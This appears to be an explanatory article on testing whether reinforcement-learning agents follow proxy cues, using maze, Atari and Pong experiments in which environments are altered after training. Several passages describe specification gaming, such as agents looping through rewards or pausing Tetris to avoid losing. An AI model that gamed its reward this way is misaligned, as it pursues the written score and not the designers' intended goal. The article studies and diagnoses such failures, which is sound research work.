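# Testing whether reinforcement-learning agents rely on proxies by changing their environments

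## What does it mean for a trained agent to rely on a proxy?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The reward is a number that the designers choose to represent something they want done, such as winning a game or keeping a robot upright. If some cue accompanied success throughout training, the agent may have learned to follow that cue instead of pursuing the designers' goal. It can still collect plenty of reward, but it will fail in situations where following the cue doesn't achieve the goal. Such a cue, or a goal built on it, is called a proxy. Researchers look for proxies by changing the environment after training and observing what the agent does.

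### The parts of a reinforcement-learning problem

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its argument with a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. The mouse is the agent. At each step it receives an observation, such as a picture of the whole maze, and picks an action, which is to move one square up, down, left or right. The environment is the program that runs the maze. It moves the mouse and sends back a reward, say 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for anything else. An episode is one run, which ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or time runs out.

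The agent's policy is its learned rule for choosing an action from what it observes. Its return is the total reward it collects in an episode. Most algorithms discount later rewards, so that the return becomes

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

with $\gamma$ somewhere between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, cheese on the tenth move is worth $0.9^9$, about 0.39, and cheese on the twentieth move about 0.14, so a short path beats a long one. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state the standard learning problem in one line: find the policy with the highest expected return.

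Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network, a function with a great many adjustable weights, to represent the policy or the values behind it. Deep Q-Networks (DQN), the algorithm that made the approach famous on Atari games, trains a network to estimate the discounted return that will follow each possible action. The agent then mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. After a move from state $S$ to state $S'$, with action $A$ and reward $R$, the algorithm changes the weights $\theta$ by a rule that Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, write as

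$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big[R + \gamma \max_a \tilde q(S',a) - q(S,A)\big]\,\nabla_\theta\, q(S,A).$$

The prediction error in the bracket is the reward just received plus the highest estimated value of any next action, minus the value the network had predicted. A positive error raises the estimate for the action taken, and a negative one lowers it. The $\tilde q$ comes from a second copy of the network, which changes more slowly to keep training stable, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Other algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjust the probabilities of actions directly. In both cases, the designers' purpose enters the update only through $R$.

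### Two rules with the same score

Suppose the cheese sits in the top-left corner of every training maze. Going to the cheese and going to the top-left corner then require the same moves in every training state and earn the same return. More exploration does not help distinguish the two goals, because the mouse can visit every square of every training maze without finding cheese anywhere else.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a proxy goal as a reward function whose best behaviour resembles that of the true goal in most training situations and differs radically in some new ones. They call a maze $m$ "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy $\tilde R$ is also optimal for the true goal $R$:

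$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi; m) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi; m),$$

where $V$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$. Heading for the corner costs nothing in such a maze, so training there cannot discourage it. The correlation need not even be perfect. Scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and let one training maze in a thousand have its cheese elsewhere. A corner-seeking policy gives up at most 0.001 of the average return, and a training run that stops within that distance of the optimum may have ended on exactly this policy.

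Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies under every training condition. In such an environment, a training method that is indifferent among equally capable agents may produce one that optimises the wrong goal under other conditions. The result follows almost directly from the definitions and shows only that this can happen. Real training methods probably always favour some rules over others, and experiments are needed to find out whether the favoured rule is the intended one.

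A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a proxy cue and works only while that cue stays correlated with the right answer. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave a toy example in which a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when Geirhos and colleagues broke the link between shape and position, which showed that it had learned to use position.

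An agent that plays from a screen has many more cues it could rely on. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, rewarding them for moving forward. An importance map, a picture marking the parts of an image that most affect an agent's output, highlighted the timer in the corner, which advances as the character does. Song and colleagues then trained an agent that received only the scoreboard as input, and it still reached the training target of 5,000 points of reward. When they instead covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. These gains are modest, and the agents probably still had other shortcuts, since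 the map also highlighted clouds and background textures, which move in step with progress too.

### Underspecification

The maze and the star pictures are both cases of what D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, can affect which model it returns. D'Amour and colleagues varied only such choices in models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health-record prediction. They then ran stress tests, which evaluate a model on inputs designed to probe one aspect of its behaviour. In every field, models with matching scores on the held-out data behaved differently on the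 stress tests.

In the familiar cases of misleading data, a bad cue carries real information during training, and a model must use it to get the best score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The maze is different because a cheese-seeking policy would have scored just as well as the corner-seeking one, so training scores gave no basis for choosing between them. Designers cannot fix this by picking the best scorer afterwards. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) conclude in *Predicting is not Understanding* that scores on familiar data cannot select the model that will generalise without further assumptions.

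### A bad reward, a wrong goal, a lost skill

Relying on a proxy is one of several ways an agent can fail to do what its designers intended. With a few hypothetical changes, the maze can illustrate the others too.

Suppose the designers want the mouse to reach the cheese and stop there, and give it one point each time it arrives on the cheese's square. The mouse learns to step off and on again until time runs out. This is specification gaming, in which an agent earns high reward as the reward is written but fails to do what the designers intended. The reward is at fault, and anyone who watches the mouse in its training maze can see the problem.

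The designers fix the reward so that it gives the mouse one point the first time it reaches the cheese, then ends the episode. In every training maze, though, the cheese is still in the top-left corner. After training, they move it to the middle. The mouse navigates the maze well, but it walks past the cheese and stops in the empty corner. It has kept its skill at navigating but pursues the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

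In another case, the cheese is back in its corner but the walls are a different colour, and the mouse pushes against the nearest wall until the episode ends. This is a capability failure, because the mouse is no longer competently pursuing any goal. It earns a return of zero, as the corner-seeking mouse did, and only the path through the maze distinguishes the two cases.

Specification gaming occurs in ordinary game play. Machado and colleagues note that some Atari agents maximise their score by circling through small rewards while ignoring what a human would consider the point of the game. Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that learned to pause Tetris so that it would never lose. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, can occur even when all the feedback in training was correct. They reserve the term for agents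 that are still able to do the intended task. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal definition. They think goal misgeneralisation is potentially more dangerous than incompetence, which causes accidents, because a competent agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

In this literature, "goal" is shorthand for a pattern in behaviour. Shah and colleagues require only that the agent's behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, not that the agent has desires or represents a goal internally. "Proxy" means different things in reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes reward hacking, also called specification gaming, as doing well by a proxy reward and badly by the true one, so the proxy is the reward that the designers wrote down. In goal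 misgeneralisation, the written reward is sound, and the proxy is something the agent picked up while learning.

### Scoring agents where they trained

The usual way of evaluating agents cannot reveal that the mouse is seeking the corner, because it scores agents in the environment where they trained. The standard example is the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE; Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), which turns games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, into reinforcement-learning problems. The agent sees the game screen (160 by 210 pixels), chooses one of 18 joystick inputs, and typically receives the change in score as its reward. In the paper's experiments, an agent played 5,000 training episodes of a game and then 500 evaluation episodes of the same game with learning switched off.

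Bellemare and colleagues called it poor practice to train and evaluate on the same data, and they tuned their methods on five games before trying them on fifty others. This guards against tailoring an algorithm to a handful of games, but not against agents relying on proxies, because they still trained and evaluated each agent in one unchanged game.

Machado and colleagues showed that an agent could score highly in the original ALE by memorising actions. The environment was deterministic, so the same inputs always led to the same result. An algorithm called the Brute replayed the best sequence of actions it had found so far, with an occasional random move to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, it had outscored the best learning method at the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues then made the emulator repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, a change they called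 sticky actions. The Brute's average score in *Asterix* dropped from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's dropped from 3,501 to 3,123. Sticky actions are a good test for memorised sequences, but they don't change how the cues on the screen relate to one another, so a policy that depends on the wrong cue can still score well.

The same article recommended dropping the separate evaluation phase and reporting average performance late in training, on the grounds that an agent should perform well while it learns. Researchers still do this. For example, *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) has no evaluation phase and reports returns from the final tenth of training.

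Claims of superhuman play rest on scores of this kind. The usual measure is the human-normalised score,

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{A - R}{H - R},$$

where $A$ is the agent's average score, $R$ that of random play and $H$ that of a human. For Pong, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the customary reference values as −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for a professional human player. An agent that wins every point scores 21, which comes to about 1.18, and anything above 1 counts as superhuman. DQN beat the human level in 29 of 49 games, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), and later algorithms passed it in every Atari game in the benchmark.

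All the numbers in that formula come from the unaltered game. Two policies that act the same way in that game get the same score, however high it is, even if they rely on different cues. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, argue that evaluating agents this way hides shortcuts. In Pong, for example, agents had learned to use the opponent's paddle as a guide to the ball. Better scoring rules help only partly. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) supplements the game's points with measures of the goals in its manual. These can expose an agent that collects points without pursuing those goals, but an agent whose proxy coincides with the manual's goal would still get a full score.

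Testing on new levels can also fail to reveal that an agent relies on a proxy. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) objected to the custom of testing agents where they trained, and they built CoinRun, a game that can generate as many levels as needed. Even after training on 16,000 levels, agents did noticeably better on those levels than on new ones, which is evidence of memorisation. But every CoinRun level starts the character at the far left and puts the coin at the far right, so "run to the right" would work as well on new levels as "get the coin". Distinguishing those two rules requires putting the coin where the level generator never puts it, as Langosco and colleagues later did.

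To test whether an agent relies on a proxy, experimenters change the environment after training so that following the proxy and pursuing the intended goal lead to different behavior. They set one feature, such as the position of the coin, and run the trained policy with no further learning, which Kirk and colleagues call zero-shot. If the agent kept learning, it could pick up the right rule during the test, and its score would no longer reflect what it had learned in training.

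## Why change the environment instead of watching the agent play?

While the cheese stays in its corner, a mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that seeks corners behave identically. Watching ten thousand more episodes would give a more precise success rate but would not show which rule the mouse follows. Medical researchers face a similar difficulty when they judge a drug from the records of patients who chose to take it. They address it by running a randomised trial, and moving the cheese applies the same method to an agent.

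### Seeing and setting

Two things can vary together because a third thing influences both. A barometer falls before a storm because a drop in air pressure moves the needle and brings the storm. Statisticians call this confounding, and the air pressure is the confounder. Someone can test whether a falling barometer causes storms by turning the needle by hand and seeing whether a storm follows.

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three levels. The lowest level is association, or what observing $X$ tells us about $Y$. The next is intervention, or what happens to $Y$ if someone sets $X$. The highest is counterfactuals, or what would have happened to $Y$ in a past case if $X$ had been different. A shop's sales data show how much customers bought at each past price, but the owner can't use them to predict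 what would happen if the shop doubled its price, because customers would react to the change.

The notation distinguishes the lower two levels. $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the probability of $Y$ among the cases where $X$ happened to equal $x$. $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ is the probability of $Y$ when someone replaces whatever normally determines $X$ with the fixed value $x$ and leaves the rest of the system alone. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works through both for standard toy problems and shows that they can differ. As a result, a program may fail if it copies the recorded behaviour of a demonstrator who could see something the program can't.

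Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for almost all causal models, observational data don't determine the answers to interventional questions (cited in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, 2026). Researchers can sometimes answer these questions by using outside knowledge of what causes what, but not by collecting more observational data alone.

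To test whether the reward's location guides an agent in a maze, we need to know how often the agent would turn left if someone put the reward on the left regardless of what else the maze contained. This is an interventional question. Watching the agent play answers only the observational question of how often it turns left in mazes where the reward is on the left.

### A maze with grass and sand

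*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang et al., 2021), a DeepMind technical report, describes a small experiment built around this distinction. An agent walks up the stem of a T-shaped maze and turns left or right at the top, where a reward pill lies at one of the two ends. The floor is either grass or sand. In the standard mazes, the pill is always on the left with one type of floor and always on the right with the other.

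Agent A trained only on these two mazes, while agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill location. When observed in the standard mazes, both agents found the pill about 99% of the time. The choice of maze is the confounder because it determines both the floor and the pill's location, so an agent that looks only at the floor will still reach the pill.

Let $a_{\text{grass}}$ be the probability that the agent turns left when the floor is grass and the pill is on the left, and let $a_{\text{sand}}$ be the same probability for sand. What an observer measures is

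$$P(\text{turns left} \mid \text{pill left}) = a_{\text{grass}}\,P(\text{grass} \mid \text{pill left}) + a_{\text{sand}}\,P(\text{sand} \mid \text{pill left}).$$

The second factor in each term is 1 for the floor that usually comes with a pill on the left and 0 for the other floor. Whatever the agent would do in a mismatched maze therefore gets a weight of zero. For the interventional quantity, Déletang and colleagues used what is known as the adjustment formula:

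$$P(\text{turns left} \mid do(\text{pill left})) = a_{\text{grass}}\,P(\text{grass}) + a_{\text{sand}}\,P(\text{sand}).$$

Only the weights change. Each floor is now weighted by its overall frequency, $\tfrac12$, because placing the pill by hand doesn't alter the floor. An agent that follows only the floor would turn left with probability $1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$, and one that follows only the pill would do so with probability $1 \times \tfrac12 + 1 \times \tfrac12 = 1$.

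An analyst couldn't apply this formula to recordings of ordinary play, because it requires data on how the agent behaves in mismatched mazes, and the recordings contain none. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, a guide to causal diagrams, calls the missing condition positivity: every value of the supposed cause must have some chance of occurring within each group that the analysis compares. Here, on each floor, the pill would have to appear sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other. Déletang and colleagues created the missing cases by drawing a standard maze, deciding at random whether to switch the pill to the other side, and then letting the agent run.

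With the pill set on the left in this way, agent B went left with probability 0.996. Agent A did so with probability 0.536.

The 0.536 result is hard to interpret on its own. Agent A might have been following the floor, or it might have been turning at random because the mismatched maze confused it. So the experimenters also set the floor independently of the pill. Agent A then took the side that usually went with that floor about 99% of the time, which rules out random turning. Agent B took that side about half the time, as expected if it ignores the floor, since the pill was equally likely to be on either side. In both tests, a result near one half meant that the agent ignored the feature being set, and the other test was needed to show what it used instead.

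If the correlation had been slightly imperfect, watching the agent for long enough could have settled the matter. If one maze in a thousand were mismatched, an observer would have to watch about 100,000 episodes to see a hundred mismatched ones, and those rare mazes might be unusual in some other way too. An experimenter who switches the pill by hand needs only a hundred episodes and knows that nothing else has changed.

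### Pushing one agent and forcing another to move

Experimenters can also intervene partway through an episode. In another test by Déletang and colleagues, a tile at the start of a wide corridor shows whether the reward is on the left or the right at the far end. The agent sees only the squares next to it, so the tile is out of view by the time it has to turn. An agent that reliably turns toward the reward seems to have remembered the tile.

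The agent can also use its position instead of remembering the tile. It can move to one wall when it sees grass and to the opposite wall when it sees sand, follow that wall to the end, and turn towards the side it is already on. To tell these strategies apart, the experimenters waited until the agent was near the end of the corridor and pushed it across to the opposite wall. An agent that remembered the tile should cross back, while one that relied on its position should follow the new wall and finish at the wrong end.

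The experimenters tested one agent whose network had an internal memory and one whose network had none. Both solved the maze when undisturbed. After the push, the agent with a memory generally recovered, while the agent without one generally went wrong. The memoryless agent's network could not store anything from one step to the next, so the experimenters knew in advance how it had to be solving the maze. Its failure is therefore good evidence that the push measures what they meant it to.

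In a third experiment, one agent leads and another copies it, and the analyst has to work out which is which. Call the agents red and blue, and suppose for simplicity that the leader picks left or right with equal probability and the follower always copies. Both agents go left with probability one half whichever one leads, so even a thousand such observations would leave the analyst's odds at fifty-fifty, where they started.

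Now force red to go left. If red leads, blue is certain to follow. If blue leads, it makes its own choice and goes left only half the time. When blue does go left, the probability that red leads rises to

$$\frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \frac23,$$

and after five such trials with the same result it is $32/33$, or about 0.97. If blue goes the other way even once, red can't be the leader.

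These worlds are very small and the testers had built them, so they knew that the floor was worth changing. Someone who hadn't thought of the floor would have moved only the pill and found agent A performing at chance, without being able to explain why. Interventions are good at testing a suspicion, but the tester needs to have one first. Importance maps and readable policies are two possible sources.

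### What importance maps can suggest

One common way to make an importance map is to blur a small patch of the image, measure how much the network's output changes, and repeat this across the screen. Other methods compute how sensitive the output is to each pixel, or cover whole objects with the background colour. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 works that use such maps, and most of the experiments were on Atari games.

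Blurring a patch is an intervention, but it changes only the picture and leaves the game underneath the same. Blurring the ball in Breakout, for example, doesn't show what the agent would do if the ball were somewhere else. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, point out that blurring produces images the game could never generate, and that the network's response to such images may not mean much.

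They also surveyed 90 papers to see how researchers had been using the maps, and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent was doing, and only three came with any further experimental evidence. Some would have been hard to test, such as the claim that an agent playing *Seaquest* had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

In one of the three exceptions, Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that an agent had memorised routes in *Ms. Pac-Man*. To check this properly, they placed an extra pellet right beside a path it had taken in training. The agent left the pellet uneaten and repeated its earlier moves.

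Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets an experimenter set the position of every object, so the game's own program drew the altered scenes. For each claim, they predicted what would happen to the map or to the agent's play if the claim were true.

The best-known claim concerns Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Good players open a tunnel at one side so that the ball gets behind the wall. When a trained agent opened a tunnel, the map highlighted the area around it, which suggests that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks sideways. The highlight grew weaker when the tunnel moved left and stronger when it moved right, and moving the ball and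 paddle across as well did not restore the original pattern. The highlight depended on the tunnel's position on the screen, so it was poor evidence that the agent had a general notion of a tunnel. However, the experiment measured the map rather than the agent's shots, and the agent may still have been aiming at tunnels in the usual place.

In *Amidar*, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. The agent might have been using the score to track its position along a memorised route, much as the *Sonic* agents could play from the scoreboard alone. To test this, Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

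Each change altered how much reward the agent collected over the first 1,000 steps, usually because the agent died early. The agent evidently depended on the score display, so the map was right to highlight it. But the highlight on the score stayed almost the same whether the agent was playing fairly well or badly. For maps based on whole objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in the highlight ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. Atrey and colleagues describe all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, although three of the four are significant according to the p-values in their appendix. The correlations are weak in any case, and nobody could have predicted from the map which changes would hurt the agent most.

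The third claim rested on a mistaken impression that enemies in *Amidar* lit up when they came close to the player, as they would if the agent had learned to watch for nearby danger. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its highlight ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies, with no consistent pattern. This cast doubt on the claim before anyone changed the game. When the experimenters then moved the enemies nearer or farther away, every correlation was within 0.07 of zero.

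They concluded that importance maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing but can't explain it. More recently, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) tried to make this exploration more systematic in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They added up the importance that fell on each object over a fixed set of 50 frames, which gave them numbers they could compare across agents. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the total in agents trained with DQN and its variant QR-DQN, but about 20% in agents trained with PPO and A2C.

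Beylier and colleagues then recoloured the bricks and measured the relative change in reward,

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{changed}} - r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}},$$

over ten episodes for each agent. A value of 0 means that the agent played as well as before, and −1 means that it scored nothing. DQN and QR-DQN agents came close to −1 during training, while A2C and PPO agents stayed around 0. Recolouring the score display or the wall, which had received little importance in any of the agents, made no measurable difference.

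Here the maps did predict which agents would fail, and ordinary scores would not have, because QR-DQN had scored about as well as A2C and PPO. The maps also matched agents' behavior in a version of Pong with a second ball that never affected the reward. Agents trained on it still gave that ball some importance, and in trials where they could reach only one of the two balls, they sometimes went for the one that didn't affect the reward. Across versions of the game, agents mostly went for the ball that had received more importance.

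Even so, Beylier and colleagues hold that importance totals alone can't establish that a policy uses a feature, so they pair the totals with tests of behaviour. The Breakout result shows that the DQN agents depended on the colour of the bricks, but the collapse to near zero could mean either that they had been following a proxy or that the new colours had left them unable to play.

### Policies that can be read

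Some policies are simple enough for a person to read. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the observation, such as "is there lava ahead?", and each chain of answers ends in an action. If the tree is small, it seems that anyone could find the agent's shortcuts by reading it.

This works only if the tree itself is the agent. The usual approach is to train a neural network and then fit a tree to imitate it, but the tree can behave quite differently from the network. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) reports an average return of −191 for the network and −1,251 for a small tree copied from it on a pendulum swing-up task. A reader who found a shortcut in the copy would not know whether the network had it too. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) calls this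 discrepancy between the trained policy and the applied policy "information loss".

Marton and colleagues avoid the problem with SYMPOL, a method that trains the tree itself by reinforcement learning. Across their tasks, they compared the reward of each trained policy with that of the tree they finally used. They expressed the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, where anything above 0.8 counts as large. The gap was 3.4 for small copied trees and −0.02 for SYMPOL. After pruning, the SYMPOL trees averaged about 50 nodes, few enough to read.

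The SYMPOL case study uses DistShift, a small grid world where the agent must avoid a patch of lava and reach a goal square. During training, the goal is always in the top-right corner and the lava never moves. SYMPOL solved it consistently, with an average return of 0.94, about the same as every other method tested. However, its tree contained no rule for finding the goal. The agent had learned to avoid lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall. In that layout, following the wall leads to the goal.

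Marton and colleagues predicted from the tree that the agent would fail in other mazes, and it got stuck when they moved the goal and the lava. Neural-network policies failed in the same way, but nothing about them had indicated beforehand that they would. When the researchers retrained SYMPOL on randomly varied layouts, the new tree had rules for recognising the goal and walking into it, and it solved the altered mazes. They illustrate these results with individual example mazes, so the case study shows that the failure happens but not how often.

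Marton and colleagues see readable policies as an advantage because people don't have to design complicated tests to discover such misbehaviour. In one respect, reading a tree is better than any test, because the tree specifies what the agent will do for every possible observation, including ones that no experimenter would think to try. But a policy's behaviour also depends on the maze. "Keep an empty square on your left" is a complete description of a rule, but it doesn't show where the agent will end up. The rule would succeed in any layout where the goal happens to lie along the right wall and fail in others. To find out whether it succeeds in a particular layout, someone has to run the agent there or do the same test on paper by tracing its path.

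Readable policies can also perform worse. In a simulated moon landing, SYMPOL's average return was −57, against 241 for a neural network, and Marton and colleagues acknowledge that trees may suit physical tasks less well than simple grid worlds. Agents that play Atari from the screen are usually deep networks, which have no readable rules to inspect. Even when researchers have found a suspicious rule in a tree, as they did in Pong, they have still changed the game to see whether the agent's play got much worse.

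## What happened when the opponent in Pong was hidden or frozen?

In the Atari version of Pong, two paddles move up and down at opposite sides of the screen and knock a ball back and forth. The agent controls the paddle on the right, and a program inside the game controls the one on the left. A side scores a point when the other misses the ball, and the first to reach 21 wins. Researchers report the agent's points minus the opponent's, so a 21–3 win counts as 18.

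Trained agents win at Pong easily. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that these agents relied on the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball was, a flaw nobody had reported before. The researchers first saw signs of this in an agent whose rules a person can read. They then tested for it by hiding the opponent and, separately, by freezing it.

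### An agent with readable rules

The readable agent is a SCoBot, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agent. It has to convert the screen into quantities that a person could name before it chooses an action, whereas an ordinary deep agent turns pixels into an action through layers of numbers with no obvious meaning. First, an object extractor turns the screen into a list of objects. In Pong these are the ball, the two paddles and the two scores, each with properties such as position, previous position, size and colour. Next, a fixed set of functions computes relations, such as the vertical distance between the paddles or the speed of the ball. Finally, an action selector chooses a move using only these properties and relations.

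Delfosse and colleagues used OCAtari as the extractor, which reads the objects almost perfectly from the console's memory. They trained the action selector as a small neural network with PPO and then copied it into a decision tree. Trees copied from networks can behave differently from the originals, but here the tree itself played the test games, so the agent chose its actions by the tree's rules.

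The comparison agents were ordinary deep agents that received the last four frames in black and white and were trained with PPO. Both kinds of agent trained for 20 million frames with each of three random seeds. Over 60 test episodes, the SCoBots averaged 17.2 and the deep agents 16.4. These averages give human-normalised scores of about 1.07 and 1.05, slightly above the human baseline of 1.

### A paddle that gives away the ball

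Delfosse and colleagues traced the tree's decision at one moment when the agent moved up. One of the conditions was whether the vertical distance between the two paddles exceeded 8 pixels. This was odd, because a player has to reach the ball to return it, wherever the opponent is. They took this as a sign that the agent was largely ignoring the ball.

The tree alone is weak evidence for that. The part they printed also contains several conditions on the ball's height relative to the agent's paddle, and it doesn't show how much each condition matters over a whole game. But the odd condition gave them a reason to look at how the opponent moves.

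The program controlling the opponent follows the ball, according to Blüml and colleagues. It moves its paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, with a slight lag. To measure how closely the paddle and ball move together, Delfosse and colleagues let an agent play random moves for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. The Pearson correlation was 0.996, and the rank correlations were 0.995 (Spearman) and 0.964 (Kendall).

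A rough calculation shows how useful this makes the opponent as a cue. With a correlation of 0.996, predicting the ball's height from the paddle's height leaves an error of

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.996^2} \approx 0.09$$

standard deviations. The agent's paddle moves over a range of 156 pixels. If the ball's height were spread evenly over that range, its standard deviation would be about 45 pixels and the typical error about 4. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an agent that simply kept level with the opponent would usually be close enough to hit the ball.

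The correlation is probably lower when a skilled agent plays. A random agent seldom gets the ball past the opponent, but a skilled one does so often, and each time the ball and the opponent's paddle must be at different heights. But these mismatches happen at the opponent's end. The agent needs the ball's height while the ball is travelling towards it, and during that time the opponent has just hit the ball and is still following it.

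The ball also flickers on the screen, and Delfosse and colleagues suggest that this makes the opponent's paddle more reliable to follow. That is plausible for agents that play from the picture, but it is less clear why the flicker would affect the SCoBots, which got object positions from the console's memory. Training agents on a version of Pong without the flicker would test the idea.

### Hiding the opponent

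In the NoEnemy test, the researchers ran agents already trained on ordinary Pong, with no further learning, in a version where the opponent's paddle was invisible. The same program still moved the paddle, which blocked and returned the ball as before.

Hiding the opponent would only slightly hurt a player who follows the ball. The player might win fewer points, because knowing where the opponent is helps with aiming, but could still return the ball.

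Delfosse and colleagues found that both the deep agents and the SCoBots fell to the level of random play, which in ordinary Pong means losing almost every game 21–0. The agents' human-normalised scores fell from just above 1 to about 0. Agents trained with DQN showed similar drops. One had comfortably beaten the visible opponent but could not return the ball once the opponent was hidden.

Importance maps had not revealed this. For both PPO and DQN agents, the maps highlighted the ball and the two paddles, the only three things on the screen that move. Anyone looking at them would have thought the agent was tracking the ball and aiming it past the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues say their results call into question both the faithfulness and the granularity of such maps. The criticism of granularity seems fairer, because the maps correctly marked the opponent as important but couldn't show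 whether the agent was using it to aim or to find the ball.

### Freezing the opponent

In the LazyEnemy test, the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. It starts moving again when the agent hits the ball back.

The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so the experimenters couldn't rewrite the opponent's program. Instead, they changed values in the console's memory while the game was running. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) explain in *HackAtari* that Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two memory cells, numbered 21 and 50. Writing to cell 21 moves the paddle, but writing to cell 50 has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next step. At every step, their software compares the ball's current and previous positions to find its direction. While the ball is heading towards the agent, the software keeps resetting the opponent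 to the height at which it hit the ball. Blüml and colleagues later simplified this by reading the ball's direction from the cell that controls its horizontal speed.

Suppose the opponent hits the ball at height 60 and the ball reaches the agent's side at height 130. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle has also moved to about 130 by then, so an agent that keeps level with that paddle will return the ball. In LazyEnemy, the opponent's paddle is still at 60, so the same agent will miss by 70 pixels, more than four times the height of its paddle. An agent that follows the ball will still return it.

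Blüml and colleagues ran this test on agents trained with six algorithms: DQN, three variants of it (C51, i-DQN and MDQN), PPO and IMPALA. IMPALA collects experience from many copies of the game at once and here used a more complex network. None of the agents had trained against the frozen opponent. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the episodes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

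| Algorithm | Ordinary Pong | Frozen opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 (17 to 19) | −15 (−17 to −12) |
| C51 | 5 (4 to 6) | −13 (−15 to −8) |
| PPO | 18 (14 to 19) | −15 (−17 to −13) |
| i-DQN | 19 (19 to 20) | −18 (−19 to −17) |
| MDQN | 20 (18 to 20) | −16 (−18 to −12) |
| IMPALA | 9 (7 to 11) | 6 (1 to 10) |

Agents trained with five of the six algorithms went from winning to losing heavily. PPO agents, for example, went from winning about 21–3 to losing about 21–6. Blüml and colleagues trained only the PPO agents themselves and took the others from public collections, so the weakness doesn't come from one team's training code.

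IMPALA is the exception. Its score fell by only 3 points and the two intervals overlap, so its agents apparently didn't depend much on the opponent's movement. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's way of collecting and reusing experience may explain why it copes better with changed games in general. But IMPALA differs from the other algorithms in several ways, and its agents were weaker than most at ordinary Pong, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

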